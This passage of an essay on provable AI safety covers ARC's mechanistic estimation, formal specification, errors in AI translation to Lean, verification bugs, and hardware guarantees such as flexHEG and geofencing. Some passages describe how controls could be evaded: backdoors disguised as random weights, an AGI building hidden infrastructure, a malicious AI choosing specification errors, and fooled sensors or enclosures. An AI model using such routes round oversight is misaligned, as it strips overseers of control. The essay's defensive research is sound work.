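ARC has done better with untrained networks, whose weights are still random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for these networks. In some tests with four hidden layers, it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate the probability of events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect. However, the method depends on the weights being random, and training is what makes a network both useful and hard to understand. ARC regards the result as the first step of something like a proof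 by induction, with a much harder step still to come.

These estimates would also give weaker protection against the opponent that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. Someone who wanted to hide a dangerous behaviour in a network could try to arrange the weights to look like noise. A proof would cover that possibility, but an estimate that treats apparent noise as real noise might miss it.

### Can AI do the interpreting?

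ARC does not expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. Its paper *Competing with sampling* says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to make accurate predictions. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial understanding in human terms. ARC's approach resembles how people now use machine-written proofs without reading them.

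*Returning to ARC*, an essay by the centre's returning executive director, sets out the two bets behind this plan. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation. The director considers this very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found reasons for the surprising patterns they came across. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so an automatic search like the one that trains a network could also explain what the network does. The director puts the chance of this below 50%. At present, finding out how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a certain kind of mathematics problem requires running it and counting. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers.

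Those odds are low for something a safety guarantee would depend on, and many engineers would rather leave the network unexplained and verify only the ordinary software around it. But AI might improve the odds. ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance and are hiring someone to automate more of their work.

AI systems learned quickly to write proofs in part because a proof checker immediately shows whether a proof is valid. Interpretability has had no comparable feedback. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of any circuit, and it is easy to reward that explanation by mistake. Some of the work on small networks could supply such feedback. In the MIPS tasks, the right outputs are known in advance, so a program can score the extracted code. A compact proof yields a number that a bad explanation cannot inflate. ARC's test is to estimate the accuracy of its 432-parameter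 network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing, and any AI system can attempt it without a human judge.

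## Can the requirements be written down?

Even an engineer who had a complete explanation of a neural network would still need a specification of what to prove about it. Writing that specification is the one task that Tegmark and Omohundro reserve for humans. Engineers can state some requirements in a few lines, but to state others they must also describe every system the program might affect. Nobody has formally stated the most important requirement, that an AI should not harm people.

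### A login

Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A first attempt might be: "Whenever the computer opens a session for a user, it has previously received a valid password for that user." This has several gaps:

- If the user typed the password last year and has since changed it, the computer has "previously received" a password that was valid then, so an intruder could get in today. The rule should require a password that is valid now, and each entry of it should open only one session.
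- An intruder who reads the user's files through some other flaw never opens a session. The rule should cover every way of reading or changing the files.
- A computer that never lets anyone in satisfies the rule. A second rule should require that the right password always works.

The repaired specification is still short, and it mentions only the computer's own inputs, outputs and stored data. It does not stop someone who has stolen the password, but anyone who reads it can see this and decide whether to accept the risk.

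### A database somewhere on the internet

The commenter on Dickson's essay who liked proof-carrying code but found the larger proposals unrealistic gave an example of a much harder requirement. A program sends requests over the internet that look innocent individually, but one particular sequence of them triggers a bug, perhaps an unknown one, in a server running an old version of MySQL. The commenter asked how anyone could specify that the program never does this.

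Write x for everything the program P receives and P(x) for everything it sends. The requirement that the program behaves as its owner wants has the form

for every x, P(x) is acceptable.

The rest of the world only supplies x, and nobody has to model it because the theorem covers every possible x, including anything an attacker might send. This is why the commenter thought that proving a program withstands attacks would be only a little harder than proving it works.

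The requirement that the program harms nothing else has the form

for every x and every system D that receives P(x), D keeps working.

If D is a single known server, engineers can include its code in the model. They don't need to know about the bug beforehand, because the bug is in the code and will make the proof fail. But a program on the internet can reach millions of systems whose code its developers have never seen. Engineers can't solve this by letting D be any system, as they did with x. For any message, someone could build a server that crashes when it receives that message, so the statement would be true only for programs that never send anything.

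Engineers can partly avoid this problem. The database's developers can publish exact rules for requests and prove that the server handles every sequence of requests that follows them. The program's developers then prove that their program follows the rules. Both proofs have the easier form, and neither team has to model the other's system. Omohundro's plan to prove that infrastructure withstands attack is similar, because if a server provably survives any request, nobody has to prove anything about the sender.

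Omohundro acknowledges that older systems, which were not designed for verification, will remain vulnerable during a difficult transition. People and ecosystems pose a more lasting problem because they have no published rules and cannot be replaced with verified versions. The commenter thought proving a piece of DNA harmless would be similar to the database problem but much harder.

Engineers also have to choose how much of the system around the program to include in the theorem. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that C code depends on a compiler and a chip, and may control something physical, such as a nuclear reactor. Including these makes the theorem more realistic, but also longer and harder for people to review.

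### Least privilege

Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access it needs, leaves engineers with fewer other systems to worry about. Half of the rule is easy to state: in every run, the program uses only the resources on its permission list.

The list of permissions must also contain nothing unnecessary. One could require that removing any permission would make some legitimate task impossible, but then someone has to list the legitimate tasks. Listing them is feasible for an assistant that books flights, but not for one meant to help with anything.

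There can also be several minimal lists of permissions. If the booking assistant needs a passport number, it could read a scan of the passport or search old emails. Either permission is enough, so both lists are minimal, but access to the mailbox exposes far more. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of access are more dangerous.

Even with the best list, a program could misuse access it needs. The program in the database example may have a good reason to send requests to that server. Least privilege makes the problem smaller, but solving the rest still requires a model of the server.

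### Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

The order of priority is easy to formalise. A program can discard every action that breaks the First Law, then choose among the rest by the Second, and so on. The First Law itself is the difficulty:

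- **Harm.** A surgeon cuts people open to help them. A robot that takes someone's job or tells a painful truth may also do harm, depending on the definition.
- **Risk.** Almost every action has some tiny chance of injuring someone. A law that allows no risk forbids nearly everything, and a law that allows some risk needs a limit.
- **Inaction.** To find out whether inaction allowed some harm, one has to know what would have happened otherwise, which takes a world model. People are also always coming to harm somewhere, so a robot that took the law literally might never be free to follow an order.
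- **Conflict.** If two people are drowning and the robot can save only one, every available action breaks the law.

The last problem is especially bad for proofs. If a theorem assumes that the robot always obeys the First Law, that assumption is impossible to satisfy in the drowning case, so any conclusion follows from it.

Stuart Russell has suggested an approach that avoids defining harm. The machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, which it would be uncertain about and would learn from human behaviour. He hopes for a theorem that such a machine would, with very high probability, do almost as well for humans as any machine with the same abilities. But the theorem would need a formal account of how behaviour reveals preferences, since someone who smokes, for example, does not necessarily prefer to be ill. The theorem would also need a rule for combining the preferences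 of people who disagree.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" has to impose those requirements. Some of these are harder to state than others. Engineers could express much of "never escapes" as a limit on the data that leaves a building. "Never lies" is harder, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and a speaker can also mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. Stating "never invents bioweapons" requires a model of biology.

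### How far the easy specifications go

Proponents reply that people should start with requirements that are easy to state. Meeting one of these may also guarantee a less strict requirement that nobody can state. If a medical chatbot can only choose among a thousand answers that doctors have approved, it can't invent dangerous advice, even though nobody has defined "dangerous". Omohundro similarly argues that people should be extremely conservative wherever they can't tell what is safe, and that the creator of a system has to demonstrate its safety.

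The logic is sound, but the approach would make an AGI less useful. An AGI would be valuable largely because it could do things that nobody had listed in advance. Under this approach, it could still invent a new algorithm or circuit and prove that it meets a specification. But it would be much less useful for work such as advising a government or running a company, where people can't specify a good result.

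Easy specifications also protect only the systems people have secured. Another commenter suggested that an AGI might build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this was a potentially huge problem, and said that his eventual designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. Easy specifications could therefore help a lot with securing computers and somewhat with limiting what an AGI can do, but they help very little in specifying what it should do with the abilities it keeps.

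### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

People and AI systems also make mistakes when they formalise requirements that are clear. Mathematics provides good examples, because a theorem's meaning is usually settled before anyone translates it into Lean.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four tests for AI-written Lean code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

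Someone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake when the proof failed. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the statement easier to prove. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The Lean code does prove the theorems it states, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

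Reading a formal statement is not always enough to establish that it is right. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most important ones, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out one of the groups, for instance, the classification would have been false and Axiom could not have proved it. A proof is less reassuring for a safety specification, where the likely mistake is to leave out a requirement, which only makes the proof easier.

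The second test is whether the code compiles. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Errors in translation

Autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary language into a formal language, can hide mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI had to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. When the AI translated the step, it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. In another study they cite, an AI agent produced graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

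In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but find that the code does not follow the English paper. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. For another bound, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

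These mismatches matter to anyone who wants to learn from the English proof or reuse its lemmas, but they matter less for verified software, because its users need the final statement to be right and can ignore how the AI proved it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a perfect translator of mathematics can't exist. Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients and a fixed number of variables, at least ten.

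1. The author picks a polynomial p from the list and calls its first variable n.
2. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers for the other variables.
3. The author defines r = 1/(N + 1).
4. The author claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line is school algebra, but r exists only if N does. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine whether N exists for every polynomial on the list, even if it could look up whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can compute in general. More complicated definitions of N make the problem harder without limit.

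The theorem applies to a translator that must handle every such text and always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. It would also apply to a human who worked by rules that a computer could follow. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", or to one that may add "if N exists" to the claim as a visible condition, although Bastounis and colleagues might not call the conditional version faithful. Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing simpler definitions, so it is not a serious obstacle to specifying a login system.

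Lean's handling of the missing N is a more practical danger. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof. A safety specification could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it requires the highest temperature reading to stay below 100 degrees, in a language where the maximum of an empty list is 0. The requirement would hold even if the sensor had failed and sent no readings.

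In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta said the AI had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. A Lean user who went through that book reported that every formalised statement he examined contained a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AIs to check whether the translations were faithful.

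### Eleven instructions in SP1

Similar mistakes occurred in verified software. SP1 Hypercube, from the company Succinct, produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor, so others don't have to rerun it. Each of its "chips" is a set of equations that describes a group of processor instructions. In October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 instructions in Lean against the official RISC-V specification.

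Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 had these problems:

| Instructions | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| One comparison | The theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, so it covered no cases |
| One kind of jump | An assumption left out the inputs that SP1 handled wrongly |
| Four that load two or four bytes | The specification described loading one byte, and the proofs were unfinished |
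| Two that load one byte | The specification was right, but the proofs were unfinished |
| One that loads eight bytes, and two that build constants and addresses | There was no theorem |

The jump instruction adds two numbers and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1,001 should lead to address 1,000. SP1 left out the second step and crashed when the sum was odd. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, which excludes all odd sums, the only ones that the second step changes. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, but an attacker might use one to stop the system from working. The verification team had set out to show only that SP1 accepts no wrong results, so the crash was outside its stated scope. Succinct has since fixed the bug.

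The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the jump bug. An AI-assisted audit then listed every theorem's assumptions and compared them with the official specification. The audit found the impossible assumption and the wrong loading widths. The impossible assumption came from a copying mistake, and the comparison instruction itself had been correct.

### Checking a specification

People can check a short specification by reading it. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct relied on this as the main safeguard when it used Claude to formalise 30 pages of new cryptography. The project took one to two times as long as writing the cryptography paper, while formalisation commonly takes ten times as long. It also revealed that a privacy guarantee was slightly weaker than the paper claimed.

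Claude wrote the proofs largely alone, but people had to review the definitions and theorem statements over dozens of rounds. Claude repeatedly got the order of "for every" and "there exists" wrong, which is easy to overlook. For example, "every lock has a key that opens it" means something very different from "there is a key that opens every lock". Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which makes a security theorem weaker. The reviewers found most of these problems only once they had a document showing the English and the Lean side by side. Dalal recommends writing the statements by hand next time.

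Another reason to write the requirements by hand is that human mistakes are more or less random, while a malicious AI would choose its mistakes. But a full cryptographic protocol can take a thousand lines of Lean to state, and reading that much carefully takes a lot of work. *FormalTCS* (2026), which tests AI on research in theoretical computer science, reports that formal theorem statements needed revision in 31% of cases, about twice the rate for formal proofs.

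AI can help with the reading if it has a strict procedure. *AIProver* (2026) makes its AI go through the English one clause at a time and find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each clause. The AI then checks the Lean statement for anything that is not in the English. This second check could have caught the change that made x a natural number.

Engineers can also test a specification on answers they already know to be right or wrong. Suppose a program should return the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7:

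| Specification | 7 (right) | 3 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 10 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The result is in the list | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The result is at least as large as every entry | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every entry | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

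All four specifications accept the right answer, so only the wrong answers reveal which ones are too weak.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show why such tests are necessary. They had an AI solve short programming tasks with a published method that uses Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be. The published method relied on example tests instead. Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which always proves something about a separately written specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though some of the tests may have been wrong.

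Running a specification on examples seems to work better than asking an AI to judge it. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which this caught errors that AI judges had missed. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used tests to check specifications that AI had written in Dafny for small problems, and found none that were too weak among the 108 problems it solved. Engineers can also introduce small errors into a correct program and see whether the specification still accepts it, as Google DeepMind did with two old bugs in Signal.

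Two people or AI systems can also formalise the same requirement separately, and a prover can then try to show that the two versions are equivalent. If one version of Fermat's theorem allowed zero and the other did not, the prover would soon find the difference. This works only if the two make different mistakes, and two copies of the same AI might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

Tests could even help with requirements that nobody can define. People often agree that a particular act was harmful without being able to say exactly what harm is, so researchers could expose crude mistakes in a proposed definition by testing it on thousands of cases that people have judged. But an AI searching for plans that the definition allows would not be limited to cases like those, and a very capable one might find plans that no human judge had considered.

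## Can a proof cover hardware and the physical world?

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters its user sends. Supporters and critics of proof all want these machines to be unable to make smallpox. They disagree about whether anyone could prove that a machine meets this requirement, partly because they have different theorems in mind. Some of these theorems describe only the machine, while others must also describe the people its products might harm.

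### The DNA synthesiser

Dickson takes the goal to be a proof that whatever the machine makes is harmless. A new sequence might encode a virus, or someone might insert it into human cells with gene-editing tools. He argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a human body is to simulate both for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal cell" of two billion atoms, which is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each cell were as simple as the minimal cell and none of them interacted, simulating a body for one year would take about 10^18 times as much computation.

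Critics of Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was only to prove that the machine cannot make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues give that example, but they also write about keeping the risk of harmful applications below a bound, which is closer to Dickson's reading. Omohundro suggested a third version, in which the machine makes only sequences that a governing body has cryptographically signed.

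| Theorem | What the proof has to model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the machine makes will harm people | The machine, human bodies and whatever people do with the DNA | Very little, if anyone could prove it |
| The machine makes nothing on a list of pathogens | The machine and a rule for comparing sequences | New pathogens, and variants that the rule misses |
| The machine makes only signed sequences | The machine and the signature scheme | Mistakes by the people who sign, and theft of their key |

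Dickson's argument about simulation is strong against the first theorem but doesn't affect the other two, because they leave it to whoever writes the list or signs the sequences to judge which sequences are dangerous. They therefore offer little protection against a new virus that those people fail to recognise. Omohundro accepts that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a sequence is dangerous. He was more concerned that in 2024 anyone could buy a synthesiser with no controls for a few thousand dollars. A machine that reliably requires a signature would be a big improvement on that.

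### Known physics and engineering models

All three theorems need a model of a physical machine. Dickson doubts that the sciences have complete enough rules for this, while Omohundro thinks the rules are already known. Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in everyday experience. Both theories hold at energies up to at least 10^11 electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers also have equations and tables for fluids, bearings and circuits, and rules for safe design. Omohundro expects AI to translate all this into Lean, so that a bridge design could come with a proof that it follows the rules.

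He also points out that engineers can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. His example is a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. The weight's distance from its resting position is x, its speed is v and its acceleration is a.

1. The equation of motion is m·a = −k·x.
2. The energy is E = ½m·v² + ½k·x².
3. The energy changes at the rate v·(m·a + k·x), which is zero by step 1, so E stays constant.
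4. Since ½k·x² can never exceed E, the distance x can never exceed √(2E/k).

A weight pulled out 10 cm and released will therefore never go further than 10 cm, however long it swings. The model omits friction, but friction only removes energy, so the limit still holds. The model also omits the possibility of someone pushing the weight in time with its swing, which would add energy and carry it past 10 cm.

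One commenter objected that the links between levels of physics are local and empirical. Physicists simplify differently for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they often measure what happens at the higher level because they cannot derive it from the lower one. The commenter argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers often make things stronger than they need to be, which damps effects that nobody can model well.

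Another commenter defended only Omohundro's claim that the laws of physics are known, and probably shared the doubts about formal verification. The commenter argued that physicists generally know what each simplification leaves out and can do a more accurate calculation if necessary. But knowing the laws is not enough for a proof, which also requires a limit on the error that each simplification introduces.

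Measurements can supply such a limit for ordinary conditions, but an adversary may create unusual ones. The first commenter pointed out that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule in the handbook, since the rules were written for honest designers. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He would add some well-tested physical assumptions to the proofs as axioms and watch for AIs capable of violating them.

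It is also hard to choose how much physical detail a proof should model. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial if it models the ship's power system as a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but the calculation is impossible at the level of basic physics. Omohundro answered that engineers cannot prevent all physical failures, but they can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

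### Measuring the starting state

Dickson sees the need to measure a system's starting state precisely as a major obstacle. How precise the measurement must be depends on whether small errors grow. If engineers measure the spring's initial stretch 1% too low, the proved limit is also 1% too low, and that error does not grow over time.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every second, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes about a metre after 20 seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten seconds. Ammann's reply to Dickson, that only exact predictions need complete data, helps less here. A theorem can cover a whole range of starting states, but the range of possible outcomes soon becomes too wide to be useful.

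Dickson's example, a human brain, is far beyond what anyone can measure. By contrast, the synthesiser that checks signatures can read everything the proof depends on exactly, because the requested sequence, the signature and the machine's stored keys are all digital.

### What engineers prove about vehicles

Autonomous vehicles are a good test of how far proofs reach. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, reacts within half a second and then slows by at least 6 metres per second every second. It stops within

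20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres.

An engineer can prove that this car never hits a stationary object that its sensors report at least 50 metres ahead. The theorem covers every such case, but its model of the car is a point on a line with perfect sensors and reliable brakes. If ice reduces the car's deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 110 metres to stop. The theorem also does not cover an object that the sensors miss, or a child who steps out 15 metres ahead.

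Proofs about real vehicles use richer models than the Mars lander example, but they too cover only part of what could go wrong. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a partial verification of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They assumed that aircraft respond correctly to its advice and have no mechanical faults. The proofs were still useful and exposed possible problems, which the researchers studied further in simulations.

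### From a circuit diagram to a chip

Tegmark and Omohundro want a general theory of compliant hardware that covers locks, motors and DNA synthesisers as well as chips. They would describe a physical device as a computation, bound the error in that description, and use the bound to derive limits on what the device can do.

Chips are the easiest of these to cover with a proof because their designers already suppress errors. Suppose a circuit reads anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 volts as 1, while each component outputs at most 0.1 volts for a 0 and at least 0.9 volts for a 1. If a disturbance is less than 0.2 volts, the next component still reads the signal correctly and outputs a clean one, so errors don't accumulate even over billions of components. The digital model is exactly right as long as every disturbance stays below that limit and signals arrive on time.

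An attacker can try to exceed the limit with heat, a laser or a sudden change in the supply voltage. Rowhammer does this from software, by disturbing a memory cell through its neighbours. An attacker can also get information from a side channel, such as the chip's power consumption, without disturbing the computation. A theorem that a program never outputs its secret key can be true even though the key leaks this way, because the digital model does not include power consumption. A proof covers only the physical effects in its model, and a chip has many others.

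Omohundro proposes countering rowhammer by modeling the electrical effect, working out every pattern of memory access that triggers it, and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. That might work for rowhammer, but it would require accurate data on real memory chips, which vary.

Even the digital part of the work is unfinished. A chip engineer who commented on Dickson's essay wrote that designers formally verify small parts of a chip and rely on simulation for the whole. In one 2023 project, proving that a circuit divides numbers correctly took seven and a half hours of computing. AI is starting to help with larger designs, as the recent proof about a multicore processor shows. The case study in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) covers a single module of NVDLA, an open-source AI chip design. The module receives requests to configure the chip,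 and the study examines whether unauthorised ones can get through.

### A second processor that enforces the rules

Engineers may not need to verify a whole AI chip if a smaller, trusted one controls it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe such a design, called flexHEG, in a report that ARIA commissioned. In its most secure form, it works as follows:

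1. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so that all data and instructions pass through it.
2. It checks them against a set of rules, such as a limit on the total amount of computation used for training.
3. If the chip complies, the processor can sign a certificate, which proves compliance without revealing the developer's secrets. If the chip doesn't comply, the processor can stop it.
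4. A sealed enclosure protects both chips.
5. The rules can change only if enough of the specified parties approve.

One possible rule is that a program must carry a valid proof, as in the GPU that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. The guarantee processor could be simple and open-source, and nobody would have to trust the inner workings of the AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between GPUs would use about 3% of the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that if manufacturers built it into new chips, replacing the older chips in frontier AI development would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years. Adding it to existing machines, for example by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but the system would be easier to bypass. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still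 described full governance by the chip itself as unavailable for most hardware.

Dalrymple, also known as Davidad, is more confident about the software such a processor would run. In the talk *flexHEG*, he says that a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed between 2013 and 2017 that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs "in the software domain". That qualification matters because an attacker with physical access to the chip can also attack the hardware.

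### Tamper detection and key erasure

The enclosure is meant to stop that attacker. Petrie and Aarne describe walls containing a fine pattern of conducting material. Drilling through a wall changes the pattern's electrical properties, and a circuit inside can respond within about a millisecond. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and changes in voltage or temperature. Voltage matters because a chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its basic software at startup, and a precisely timed voltage glitch can make unsigned software pass the check.

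The right response to tampering depends on what the attacker wants. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), tampering always erases the secret keys, so the attacker cannot use the chip to sign false certificates. An attacker who only wants the chip's computing power may not need the keys, so the design can also disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

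False alarms are expensive when they permanently damage the chip. If 100,000 chips each had a false alarm once a century on average, their owner would lose about 1,000 chips a year. One gentler option is to derive the key from the enclosure's electrical properties, so that breaking the wall destroys the key, even without a battery. But deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow, and an attacker might still read it while the chip is using it.

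AI chips also produce up to 1,200 watts of heat each, so air or liquid has to carry it out of the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that engineers have not yet tested existing defences extensively on these chips.

Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. Today's evidence is much weaker. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although someone broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. If that cost is high, enclosures could still prevent cheating that involves 100,000 chips. They would be less reassuring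 for a DNA synthesiser, because an attacker might need to defeat only one machine.

### Trustworthy sensors

An attacker may find it easier to fool a sensor than to break an enclosure. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors. A simple theorem shows that if attackers control fewer than half of them, the middle reading always lies within the range of the honest readings. Suppose three honest thermometers read 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees, and an attacker makes two others report 90. The middle reading is 20.3, so the attacker has hardly changed the result.

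The theorem assumes that uncompromised sensors measure the right thing. An attacker could warm the air around all five thermometers without taking over any of them, and every reading would be wrong about the rest of the room. Similarly, a camera can sign a genuine recording of a staged scene, because the signature proves only which camera made the recording.

Measuring several different quantities makes this sort of deception harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining an AI chip's power use, network traffic and memory contents to find out what it is doing, because an attacker would have to fake all of them consistently. An early flexHEG prototype relies on detailed power measurements. To base a proof on combined measurements, engineers would need a model of which combinations an attacker can fake, and such a model is much harder to establish than the theorem about thermometers.

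### Chips that people can inspect

Proofs about a design are of little use if the factory has built something else. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. If 1% of the chips have a flaw that scans can detect, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If only one chip in 100,000 is flawed, the chance of finding it by sampling falls to 0.3%. Sampling therefore works better against cheating that needs thousands of altered chips, such as secretly training a large model, than against an attack that needs just one.

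Another option is programmable chips, whose regular structure may make alterations easier to spot and whose configuration people can publish and check. A device could also contain processors from three manufacturers and follow the majority, so that a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to compromise the device. These methods reduce the need to trust any single factory. Tegmark and Omohundro want a guarantee for each device, which would also require a proof that the scan reveals every dangerous flaw.

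### Networks that survive attacks

Some devices will fail or be taken over by attackers, so Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about whole networks. Computer scientists have had useful theorems for this since 1980, when they showed that devices exchanging unsigned messages can always reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are compromised. A network of 100 devices can therefore tolerate 33 compromised ones. Signatures relax this limit because they prevent a device from misreporting another device's messages.

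The number is hard to justify. Random faults rarely affect a third of a network at once, but if all the devices have the same design, one flaw may let an attacker take them all over. Encryption can also spread the damage. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each processor sends the same data to many others and shares one key with all of them. Anyone who breaks into a receiver can use that key to read the sender's data or forge the sender's messages. The sender could limit the forgery by occasionally signing messages with a private key that it never shares.

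Commercial chips already have part of what such a network needs. With attestation, a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. This shows what is running, but not that the software meets a specification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that the protected mode of existing GPUs does not yet support work spread across several GPUs, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. Nvidia has had a solution for a single rack since January 2026. According to VentureBeat, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to 72 GPUs and encrypts the links between them.

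### Quantum verification

Tegmark and Omohundro also want to extend formal verification to quantum computing, because the universe itself appears to be quantum. Proofs about quantum programs can be quite ordinary algebra. Two numbers, a and b, describe a quantum bit, and one common operation replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying it again gives

((a + b) + (a − b))/2 = a and ((a + b) − (a − b))/2 = b.

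Doing the operation twice restores every possible state. Testing could never establish this, because there are infinitely many states and measuring a quantum bit generally disturbs it. Larger systems quickly become too big to simulate, since describing 50 quantum bits takes 2^50 numbers, about 10^15. A proof may be possible without writing these numbers down.

Better quantum logic would help with devices that depend directly on quantum effects. It would help less with an ordinary GPU, because engineers would still need to know which equations describe a particular transistor and how large the error is. A more immediate concern is that a future quantum computer could forge many of today's digital signatures, so Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to use signatures that would resist such an attack.

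### AI that works only in one place

Geofencing, one of the simple controls that Tegmark and Omohundro propose for AI, can rely on a law of physics. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip to a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, whatever signed the number is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China.

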